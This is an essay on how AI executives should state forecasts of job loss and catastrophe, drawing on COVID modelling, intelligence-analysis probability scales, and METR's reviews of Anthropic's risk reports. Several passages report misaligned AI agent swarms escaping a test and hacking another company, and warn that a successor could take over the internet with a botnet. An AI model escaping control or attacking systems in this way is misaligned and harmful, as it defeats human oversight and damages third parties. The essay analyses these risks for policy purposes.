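The best-known recent case of a forecast reshaping policy is Report 9, which Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. They simulated how COVID-19 would spread in Great Britain and the US under different policies. Assuming each infected person would infect 2.4 others, they estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the US in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour".

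Those forecasts depended on a condition that the researchers themselves called unlikely. No government was proposing to do nothing, so 510,000 wasn't the number ministers needed. Britain had been leaning towards mitigation, which meant isolating the sick and their households and shielding the old while the virus spread through the rest of the population. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that this would halve deaths to about 250,000 but still require at least eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. The alternative was suppression, which meant much stricter rules for everybody. They expected it to reduce deaths to the thousands or tens of thousands over two years.

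The comparison with hospital capacity was the useful part for a minister because it set a threshold and separated two real options. The researchers also explained that the advice had changed because they had revised their estimates of intensive care demand in the previous few days, using data from Italy and Britain. They simulated a rule that switched restrictions on when weekly intensive care admissions reached 100 and off when they fell to 50.

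The estimate of deaths if Britain did nothing was the most widely repeated, soon without that condition. On 25 March, two days after Britain locked down, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000 if the measures held. Commentators reported that he had slashed his forecast. The next day Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, told reporters that the British researchers had adjusted 500,000 deaths to 20,000. Ferguson replied that he hadn't changed his view of how deadly the virus was. The first number assumed no action and the second assumed a lockdown, but Birx had treated the second as a correction of the first.

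Only the lower number could be checked against what happened, because its condition was met, and it was much too low. By the end of June more than 50,000 people in the UK had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates. Critics spent years attacking the 510,000 figure, which can't be checked this way, and paid much less attention to the lower one.

Later reviews mostly criticised how the government used scenarios. On 31 October 2020, officials presented a chart at a press conference to justify a second English lockdown. One of its lines reached about 4,000 deaths a day and relied on assumptions that were already out of date. A few days later, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, said that the government hadn't published the data and assumptions behind its models promptly enough, and that this could confuse the public and undermine confidence in the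 figures.

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that planners before the pandemic had relied on a single reasonable worst case, an influenza pandemic, and had mainly prepared to cope with its deaths instead of preventing them. It recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios and consider prevention in each. In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England in the first wave. That estimate has the same weakness as the 510,000 figure, because it also comes from a model and describes something that never happened.

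A forecast of what AI will do if governments do nothing is useful for getting a minister's attention, but she has to choose between measures, so an AI leader who briefs her should also give the expected outcome under each. The leader should say what each forecast assumes governments will do in the same sentence as the number, because the minister or her staff will repeat the number.

### How likely, and how sure

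Intelligence analysts have long worked on how to tell officials about uncertain dangers. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

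US agencies now have to use a fixed scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the evidence and is given as high, moderate or low. In January 2025, the CIA judged that the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely to have begun with research than with natural spread from animals, but it had low confidence in this judgement. An official who hears only the first half will think the agency has found strong evidence. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level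 in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

Lay readers often misread words for probability unless the numbers are printed beside them, and officials outside the intelligence agencies may do no better. Companies also have their own vocabulary. In section headings of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown, and calls some kinds of harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An official who read those headings with the intelligence scale in mind would take "very unlikely" to mean a 5–20% chance, which would be alarming, and wouldn't find "somewhat likely" on the scale.

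The directive has other rules that would improve AI forecasts. Analysts must separate what they know from what they assume, say what would change their minds where they can, and explain any change from an earlier judgement. Amodei went from saying AI "could" wipe out entry-level jobs to saying it "will disrupt" them. Under the directive, an analyst who made that change would have to tell readers whether the estimate had gone up or down.

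Separating likelihood from confidence is especially useful for forecasts of catastrophe. An executive can tell a minister that he puts the chance of losing control of AI at about 10%, but has low confidence in that estimate because there are no past cases. The minister can then ask what research would raise his confidence.

### Preparing now and acting on a trigger

Officials can agree today on a response to job losses that starts when published data meet set conditions, without first deciding whether Amodei or the economists are right. freesystems recommends such "self-activating triggers" because they spare governments from acting rashly on forecasts that may be wrong and from improvising during a crisis.

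The US already has an automatic trigger for unemployment aid. When unemployment in a state passes a level set in law, the extended benefits programme pays unemployed people for up to 13 more weeks without a vote in Congress. The trigger doesn't depend on why people lost their jobs, which matters for AI because economists can't yet say with any precision how many job losses it causes. A trigger based on total unemployment would also go off in an ordinary recession. That would be fine for starting aid to the unemployed, but harder to defend for starting a special tax on AI companies.

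Triggers, like forecasters, can give false alarms. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send people money automatically when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The indicator crossed that line in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. A government could limit the cost of a mistake by starting inexpensive preparations when hiring of young workers falls in occupations exposed to AI, and starting payments only when unemployment rises.

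The companies' policy papers contain much of the material for this. Anthropic's October 2025 paper sorted measures by how severe the disruption might be, from training grants that would make sense in almost any future to a sovereign wealth fund for the fastest-moving one. It also proposed taxes on computing power and an assistance programme modelled on the one for workers displaced by foreign trade. OpenAI's April 2026 paper proposed a tax on robots as well as a wealth fund and a shorter working week. For each measure, officials still need to know which indicator to watch, the level at which the measure should begin, and how long it would take to set up.

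Freesystems would leave the bargaining to those affected. It argues that lasting social contracts have been won by the people who needed them, and that voters will read an offer from the companies as an opening bid. It would prefer companies to commit now to sharing profits if measured unemployment reaches a certain level. An executive who expects mass unemployment would be promising a lot of money, while one who thinks the fears are exaggerated would expect to pay nothing, so critics such as Huang would have little reason to refuse. But because skeptics could sign so easily, signing wouldn't prove that an executive believes his own warning.

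### The same forecast in private and in public

If a company gives a minister a more alarming forecast in private than it gives the public, she can't easily act on it, because she can't explain her decision to voters. If the private forecast is milder, she may be getting a lobbyist's version. In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI law while Altman was publicly calling for AI to be regulated. Those positions are compatible, since someone can want regulation and dislike a particular bill, but officials could judge that only if both were public.

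Small differences in wording can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but hid how close the company thought it was. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, described the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. An evaluator who had read the private version calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

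Reviews by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, show what an outside check can add. In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's report didn't adequately support this claim.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reason matters more to an official than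 the verdict, because good safeguards might keep the risk low when the next model arrives, but a risk that is low only because models are weak probably won't stay low. After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

Two weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They could not publish most of their reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be a fair reason to keep it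 from rivals, but governments could ask to see it in confidence.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, but removed nothing. It has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as employees, and says it can't block what they publish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, has friends among the people it examines, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses the social ties, and its reviews have contradicted Anthropic on important points, which a captured evaluator would have avoided. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw access is stronger, and only a law can fully answer it.

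Some states have begun to write such laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits.

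These laws cover catastrophe but not job loss. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It would not require a company to disclose that it expected its next model to replace a million clerks. New York asks employers to say on legally required layoff notices whether automation was a cause, but this reveals job losses only once they are happening and relies on employers to admit automation's role.

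### What governments have done

There is little reason to credit the warnings for these laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, so Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 could not have influenced either. Earlier warnings could have helped, but SB 53 was based on a report on frontier AI that the governor had commissioned from academics.

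Executives' requests to Congress have had little visible result. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. No such agency exists, and two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and one would put government evaluators inside the companies, much as Amodei wants. None had become law. The proposals followed both Amodei's essay and the attack on Hugging Face, so it isn't clear which prompted them.

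On jobs, officials have done even less. When freesystems reviewed three years of state bills in May 2026, most bills about work dealt with employee surveillance and automated hiring or firing. No state or federal bill at that time addressed job losses as large as the executives forecast. The economists' milder forecasts give legislators a reasonable excuse to wait.

The clearest link between a warning and a government's action comes from Britain. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the one-sentence extinction statement in the speech announcing a public institute to test AI models. Three years later the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, was still testing the most powerful models. Sunak had other reasons to set it up, including a summit he was about to host, but he chose to cite the statement. Several hundred experts had signed it, and because it proposed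 no measures, he was free to choose the response.

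## Should a leader hold back a forecast because of its effects?

An AI leader can stay silent about a forecast, or share it with a minister but not a classroom, without deceiving anyone. Leaders do deceive people if they say something they don't believe or leave out a doubt or danger that their audience is relying on them to mention.

Forecasts affect what people do, so leaders have reasons to adjust them. Managers in one experiment planned to hire fewer people after hearing that AI displaces workers. A leader may want to understate a forecast to protect those jobs, or overstate it to get a law passed.

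### Effective and honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they also want to prevent a disaster, which requires media coverage, so they have to "offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

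Critics usually left out that last sentence. The *Detroit News* misrepresented the remark almost immediately, according to the blog Uppsalainitiativet (2014). In 1996 the economist Julian Simon published a version in the newsletter of the American Physical Society that included the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider never said this, and it wasn't in the *Discover* article, as Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* confirms. Simon admitted the error after the issue was printed. In his reply, Schneider (1996) objected that even the corrected quotation was out of context. He had been criticising a kind of journalism that leaves no time to explain all the caveats or all the dangers.

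The genuine quotation is still troubling. A scientist who followed the line about doubts literally would mislead people, and hoping to be both effective and honest doesn't help when he can't be both. Schneider's practical advice was better. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at different lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are subjective, and to tell audiences that deciding what to do about a danger is a value judgment.

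Amodei backs up his interviews with long essays, but that isn't always enough. A caveat that changes what a forecast means has to be in the short version too, as the headlines about Hubinger's 10% forecast showed.

### Playing a danger down

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate their conclusions, contrary to Schneider's critics, who thought they exaggerated. They called this habit "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006.

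Fear of raising a false alarm can also lead forecasters to hold back warnings. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 a hole comparable to some Antarctic ones opened over the Arctic.

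Brysse and colleagues rely on a few cases, and the IPCC's first report overestimated warming. A 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, casts doubt on their thesis and attributes the examples to a preference for what scientists can calculate. The IPCC's 2007 report fits either explanation. It projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by 2100 but left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, because models of those changes were unreliable. Other scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Readers who missed the caveat would have thought the danger was smaller than many experts did.

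AI researchers may feel similar pressure. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Executives are in a different position, because a dramatic forecast gets them on television. So the thesis is a better reason to seek out quiet researchers than to assume that executives believe worse than they say. But Brysse and colleagues also ask what scientists are preserving their credibility for if they won't use it to warn people of a real hazard, and an executive who holds back to protect his reputation should be able to answer the same question.

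### Informing and persuading

In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues proposed five rules in *Nature* for experts who communicate evidence:

- inform people rather than persuade them
- offer balance, but not false balance
- disclose uncertainties
- state how good the evidence is
- correct misinformation in advance

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested the rules together. In one experiment, 1,034 British adults read either a persuasive text about a new nuclear power station, based on government documents, or a version rewritten to follow the rules. Those who read the rewritten version trusted the information slightly more (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale) but supported the power station less. Nobody read a neutral text, so the persuasive version may have raised support, the rewritten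 one may have lowered it, or both. The result resembles Petersen's vaccine study, in which openness about drawbacks increased trust but reduced agreement.

The rules suit a doctor or a statistician better than Amodei, who wants Congress to pass laws and is entitled to argue for them. Kerr and colleagues suggest a message that contains everything the rules require and then openly makes a recommendation, though they didn't test one. That would let a leader campaign for a law without slanting the forecast behind it.

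David Spiegelhalter, one of the statisticians behind the rules, adds a requirement from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. He told the magazine *Plus* that most people will take information on trust, but those who know the subject should be able to check the working (reprinted in Freiberger and Thomas (2023), *Be clear, be trustworthy*). An executive whose evidence comes from unreleased models can meet this requirement only by giving outside evaluators access to them.

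### The best case for leaving things out

*Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Few doctors would defend that practice now, which is a reason to be wary of withholding AI forecasts to protect students.

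The philosopher Stephen John makes a much better argument for selective speech in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). He denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, sincere, honest or transparent. He argues that people who can't check the evidence on climate change, for example, rely on scientific institutions to ensure that scientists' claims meet proper standards. But many people judge those institutions by an idealised picture in which science delivers certainty and good scientists never revise their results. When they see how science really works, they may mistakenly think something has gone wrong.

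This happened in 2009, when someone released stolen emails between climate scientists, one of which mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore judges that the emails showed nothing like fraud, but many readers thought they did, so seeing more of the scientists' work made their beliefs less accurate. John therefore thinks that scientists may gloss over doubts and complications if this leads people to well-founded beliefs. But he says they mustn't assert something poorly supported for the sake of its useful effects. He calls this "wishful speaking" and defines it as "communicating ill-established claims for non-epistemic ends" (quoted in Barimah 2024, *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*).

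This gives AI leaders less freedom than it seems to, because John defends leaving out doubts only about claims that experts have already established. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment isn't established, so he would be doing what John forbids if he dropped the caveats to get a law passed. So would Huang if he tried to calm the public by promising that nobody will lose a job to AI. Both can still share their forecasts if they call them their own uncertain judgements, because they then aren't presenting them as established.

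Moore objects that this kind of simplification works only on people who already trust the speaker and don't know he is simplifying. AI executives can't count on that trust. Concealment can also cause resentment later. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says economists discuss their doubts about trade agreements in seminars but keep them out of public debate. Later research found that Chinese imports had eliminated many jobs in some American towns, and people there had reason to feel that experts had kept something from them.

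Moore also points out that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on journalists, parliamentary inquiries or campaign groups, such as the AIDS activists who learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. This answers much of John's worry. An AI company can give its full evidence to evaluators, unions and regulators who know how to read it, and the public can rely on their judgment.

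Others reject John's position on moral grounds. Kelsall argues in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* that experts in positions of public trust must earn that trust through sincerity and transparency. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* that openness shows respect for people who can deal with uncertainty and difficult collective choices. On that view, a leader who hides his doubts wrongs his listeners even if they never find out.

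### The advice against masks

Early in 2020 American officials advised the public against wearing masks, which critics have since called a well-intentioned lie to save masks for hospitals. The Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" (*Narratives, masks and COVID-19*). In March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask", and in the same interview he mentioned the shortage of masks for doctors and nurses (Greenberg 2020, *Marco Rubio says Anthony Fauci lied about masks. Fauci didn’t*). On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth masks for everyone, after researchers had found that people without symptoms were spreading the virus.

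Fauci's private writing suggests that he believed what he said. In February 2020 he told a former health secretary by email that a typical drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus". On 31 March he wrote in his diary, which a senator released in July 2026, that "we probably were too strong in saying masks do not work". *Did Fauci’s private diary entries contradict his public stances* (Tuquero, 2026) concluded that his private views largely matched his public ones, but Reason's *Anthony Fauci May Not Have 'Lied' About Face Masks* finds his explanation for changing his mind implausible.

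The officials overstated weak evidence, though they probably weren't lying. "Masks do not work" is a much stronger claim than "we don't know how well masks work", and if they made the stronger claim because of the shortage, that was wishful speaking by John's definition. They could have admitted that they didn't know and asked people to leave the masks for hospitals, though nobody knows how many people would have listened.

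The damage to trust is also uncertain. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* examined posts on the CDC's Facebook page and found 74 (7%) that were furious about the contradictory advice. People who post there aren't typical, and the count doesn't measure how much trust the agency lost. Trust in the CDC fell during the pandemic, but disputes over lockdowns, schools and vaccines may also have contributed.

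Officials can also withhold information to reassure people. In March 2020 President Trump told an interviewer that he was playing down the virus to avoid panic, and the public didn't learn this until September. *A Failure to Communicate?* reports that guidance on crisis communication warns against withholding information for that reason. An AI company would be making the same choice if it tried to calm the public by no longer mentioning a danger it still expected.

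### Warning about something you are building

The head of an AI company has less freedom than a bystander to keep a forecast of mass unemployment to himself, because he helps to create the danger and sees evidence that others can't. Barimah argues that experts take on special duties when they invite the public to rely on them, and an executive who gives interviews about the future of work invites that reliance. Under American law, too, a manufacturer can be liable for not warning customers about a danger it knew of, while a stranger who notices the same danger usually isn't.

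This duty mainly covers what a leader knows from making the models, such as what they can do, how they fail in tests and what accidents have happened. But Barimah accepts that scientists should keep some dangerous knowledge secret, such as how to build an atomic bomb. A company can announce that a model could help someone make a biological weapon without explaining how to make one.

Executives who share Jacob Coxon's fears often say that others will build the technology anyway, so it's better if careful people take part. That is consistent, but it depends on a comparison. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays out. If it joins, its safety work cuts the risk by a tenth, but the extra competition leaves everybody less time and raises it by a fifth:

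10% × 0.9 × 1.2 = 10.8%

In that case, the company has slightly increased the risk, even though it is more careful than its rivals. If competition raised the risk by only a twentieth, the risk would end up at about 9.5%, and joining would have helped. Nobody can measure these effects with any confidence, and the executive who has to estimate them profits from concluding that joining helps.

The argument that others will build AI anyway has also become weaker, because several of those others now say they want to slow down. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) describes how Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call to do so. The argument still holds if they would break an agreement, or if companies in China wouldn't join one. Even then, it only justifies building AI, and the public needs the warning more if the technology is coming whatever one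 company does. An executive's inconsistency also doesn't make his forecast false.

Silence deceives people when they have good reason to expect that the speaker would have told them. Investors have the clearest claim to be told. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that silence alone doesn't break the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can. But a company that offers shares to the public has to describe the main risks to its business in its prospectus. If its chief executive thinks the product could cause a catastrophe, leaving that out would be dishonest.

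An AI company usually has no direct relationship with the clerks whose jobs its customers may cut, so it doesn't deceive them by saying nothing. The company would deceive them if its salespeople told employers that the product replaces clerks while its advertisements told clerks that the product only helps them.

When a company withholds a forecast from voters, it matters whether the company is also trying to influence policy. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly emphasised the doubts. An AI company that lobbied against unemployment insurance while privately expecting mass layoffs would mislead voters in the same way.

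### Saying only what one knows

A critic such as LeCun could accept all this and still want executives to talk only about what AI can do and leave job forecasts to economists. Altman's mistake about office work and Hinton's about radiologists both support that rule. The rule also separates what an executive knows from what he is guessing.

Listeners confuse tasks with jobs, as they did with radiology. If Amodei says that AI will soon do everything a junior lawyer does, most of them will assume that junior lawyers will lose their jobs, and he can prevent that only by addressing jobs as well. He also knows some relevant things that economists don't, such as what employers buy his models for and whether they use the models to replace staff or assist them.

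The rule is harder to apply to catastrophe. AI developers know how their models behave in tests but not how governments or attackers will act. No profession has a record of predicting human extinction, so requiring proven skill at such forecasts would exclude everyone. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

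## What would a well-made statement look like?

In a good forecast, the speaker says how likely an event is, by when and under what conditions. The speaker also explains the basis for the forecast, what he stands to gain, and what listeners can do. Two of Amodei's statements lack some of these elements, which could be added in about 120 words. Experiments on AI messages support only a few of the elements, research in other fields supports several more, and the rest are judgements. The probabilities in the rewritten versions are invented examples, not the views of Amodei or anyone else.

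### The 2025 forecast about jobs

In May 2025 Axios paraphrased Amodei as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and might "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". The only joblessness figure it quoted directly from him comes from a scenario in which cancer is cured and "20% of people don't have jobs".

Taken literally, Amodei's forecast describes an improvement, because about 40% of American adults have no job now. Most of them are retired, studying or looking after family. He presumably meant people who want work, so he should have named the official unemployment rate. Choosing a measure requires judgement, but nobody can check the forecast without one.

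The two figures in the Axios report are also hard to connect. The US labour force is about 170 million people and unemployment was 4.2% that month, so a rise to 10–20% would put another 10 to 27 million people out of work. The reporters didn't say how many entry-level white-collar jobs there are, or estimate how many people who lost one would find other work.

The word "could" gives no probability. Research on climate and intelligence forecasts supports using a number instead, though nobody has tested this on AI forecasts. The interview included conditions: AI companies keep improving their models, the government neither regulates nor warns, and employers then replace workers "almost overnight". But the reporters didn't attach these conditions to the percentages. The recommendation to keep a condition next to its number is a judgement, and what happened to the forecast of 510,000 COVID-19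 deaths is a good reason to do so.

The evidence in the interview was thin. The recent layoffs that Axios listed at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike came to 8,000 jobs, less than a thousandth of the 10 million needed to reach the bottom of the range. Anthropic's data showed that people were using AI mainly to help with their work, although Amodei expected this to change within a couple of years. His main argument, which Fortune reported from his January 2026 essay, is that AI can substitute for human labour in general. He should give that argument and acknowledge that it is not a measurement. British research on a text about nuclear power supports being open about the quality of evidence, but it tested this only in combination with other rules.

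Amodei didn't tell Axios what would change his mind. American intelligence analysts have to say this where they can, but no experiment seems to have measured its effect on listeners, so whether to include it is a matter of judgement. He did better at saying what people could do. The article suggested that workers in vulnerable jobs rethink their careers, that Congress get regular briefings on AI, and that the government tax AI companies' revenue. Health research supports including an effective response in a warning. The AI experiment in which a hopeful message won more support for regulation also supports this to some extent.

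A version for the public, using the evidence available in late 2026, could read:

> I think there's a 25% chance that the official US unemployment rate will reach 10% by the end of 2030 if Congress does nothing new. The typical economist expects about 5%. I'm more worried because I think AI will soon do most junior office work and employers will then hire fewer people. So far, young people have lost ground in the jobs most exposed to AI, but total unemployment hasn't risen much. If that's still true at the end of 2028, I'll lower my estimate. My company sells this technology and could profit if employers believe me. You can ask your representative to support insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs. I'll publish an update every January.

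This version also puts the economists' view beside the speaker's. Research on sea-level forecasts and expert disagreement supports doing so, but only indirectly. Disclosing the company's interest has some support from mock trials, where defendants did better when their own lawyer revealed the damaging facts. The promise of a yearly update is based on judgement rather than research.

A legislator needs more detail, which fits better in a table:

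| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 25% chance that official unemployment averages at least 10% over any three months before the end of 2030, if Congress adopts no new measures |
| Chance at each pace of AI progress | Rapid 40%, moderate 12%, slow 5% |
| How likely the speaker thinks each pace is | Rapid 50%, moderate 35%, slow 15% |
| Typical economist's forecast for 2030 | About 5%, or 6% after rapid progress |
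| Evidence | Payroll data on young workers, and the speaker's own judgement of what employers will do |
| Confidence | Low, because AI has never done this before |
| Proposed measure | Insurance for workers who take lower-paid jobs, which takes 18 months to set up |
| When to act | Set it up now, and start payments if unemployment rises by 1 point within a year |
| What would lower the forecast | Unemployment still below 5.5% at the end of 2028 |
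| Speaker's interest | Sells AI to employers |
| Next review | January 2027 |

The rows on the pace of AI progress let the legislator replace the speaker's assumptions with her own. This is how the speaker gets to 25%:

0.50 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25

The average economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. If the legislator uses those weights but accepts the speaker's view of employers, the chance of 10% unemployment falls from 25% to about 13%. She can see that about half of the speaker's 25% depends on his optimism about the technology, and she can ask him to defend that optimism. No one has tested whether legislators use such a breakdown, so including it is also a judgement.

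She should also know how unsure the economists are, because if she saw only the median forecast, she could plan for far too small a fall in the workforce. HCAMag, a trade publication for human resources managers, reports that their forecasts for labour force participation in 2030, if AI progresses rapidly, ranged from 54.7% at the 10th percentile to 62.3% at the 90th, compared with 62.6% in 2025. The low end would mean about 21 million fewer people working or looking for work, though some of that fall would come from ageing.

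### The September 2026 warning

In September 2026, Amodei worried that an equally misaligned but more powerful successor to the Hugging Face swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet within 6–12 months, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This warning is better than the jobs forecast because it includes a mechanism, a period and a real incident. Tests of AI messages support warning about concrete harms rather than extinction, although they compared different topics, not vague and specific versions of the same warning. Altman's post two days later opened much more vaguely, with "two ways AI progress could go very badly", which Scribner (2026) quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. Readers who saw only that line learned that he was worried but not what he thought might happen.

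Amodei's passage gives no probability, and "could be capable" doesn't distinguish a swarm being able to take over the internet from a swarm doing it. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 60% chance that swarms will have this ability by the end of 2028 and, if they do, a 5% chance that one will get loose and use it. The speaker's estimate for an attack is then 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. A headline that gave 60% as the chance of an attack would make it sound 20 times as likely as the speaker believes.

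Amodei might object to giving any such number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what companies and governments do. That is a good reason not to give a single number, but he could give two, such as the risk with and without mandatory testing. If testing reduced the 3% risk to 1% and the attack would cost $300 billion, testing would save $6 billion on average. Health research supports telling people how much a measure would help, but experiments on AI haven't tested pairs of probabilities.

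The speaker should also make clear that the estimate is his own. In experiments on claims about AI's effects on jobs and the environment, the stated source hardly changed how people reacted, so this is a judgement about honesty, not a way to persuade. Attribution doesn't guarantee that the number will be reported accurately. Hubinger said "more than 10%", but the headline of Maxwell's article gave "10%" and credited it to an unnamed Anthropic researcher.

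The range of expert views is harder to give. Surveys have covered extinction, but there seems to be none about botnets. The analysts quoted by ABC30 disagreed about AI escaping control. Peter Slattery of MIT took the danger seriously but saw "a lot of uncertainty" about whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon thought shortages of chips and data would hold it back. A speaker can't turn this disagreement into a percentage but can truthfully report it, and research on conflicting forecasts supports doing so.

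The speakers had mixed interests. 凤凰网 pointed out that the warnings came while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI shares fell on the Monday after the warnings. President Trump, who opposed slowing down, asked when business leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. A speaker doesn't need to settle whether his interests favor giving the warning, but he should mention the share sale. Amodei did admit that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and that kind of disclosure helped in the mock trials.

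A rewritten warning could read:

> This summer, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked another company. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, and the attack did little damage. I worry that a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. I put the chance of that by the end of 2028 at 3%, or 1% if governments require outside testing of the most powerful models. These are my own estimates, and some experts are much less worried. My company sells AI, is preparing to sell shares, and has had smaller incidents like this one. You can ask your representative to support mandatory testing. I'll publish new estimates in March 2027.

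This version covers a longer period than Amodei's because a new testing law could do little within 6–12 months. Asking for the law is a single act, and health research suggests that a single act suits a frightening message. The review date is again a matter of judgement, but it matters more here than for jobs because the public has no monthly statistic to check.

### Where the aims conflict

Amodei attached conditions to his botnet warning, but the summary of Berkowitz's article for Axios left them out. It described agent swarms taking over the internet "as soon as six months from now", without the 12-month figure, the condition about misalignment, or the distinction between being able to take over and doing so.

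Speakers can't prevent this, but they can write the sentence journalists are most likely to quote so that it makes sense on its own. In both rewrites, one sentence contains the probability, the date and the most important condition. That leaves less room for anything else, so the pace of AI progress appears only in the legislator's table. A ten-second broadcast clip would also leave out the disclosure of interest and the review date. Speakers have to judge what to omit, but they should usually keep the condition, because removing it changes the prediction.

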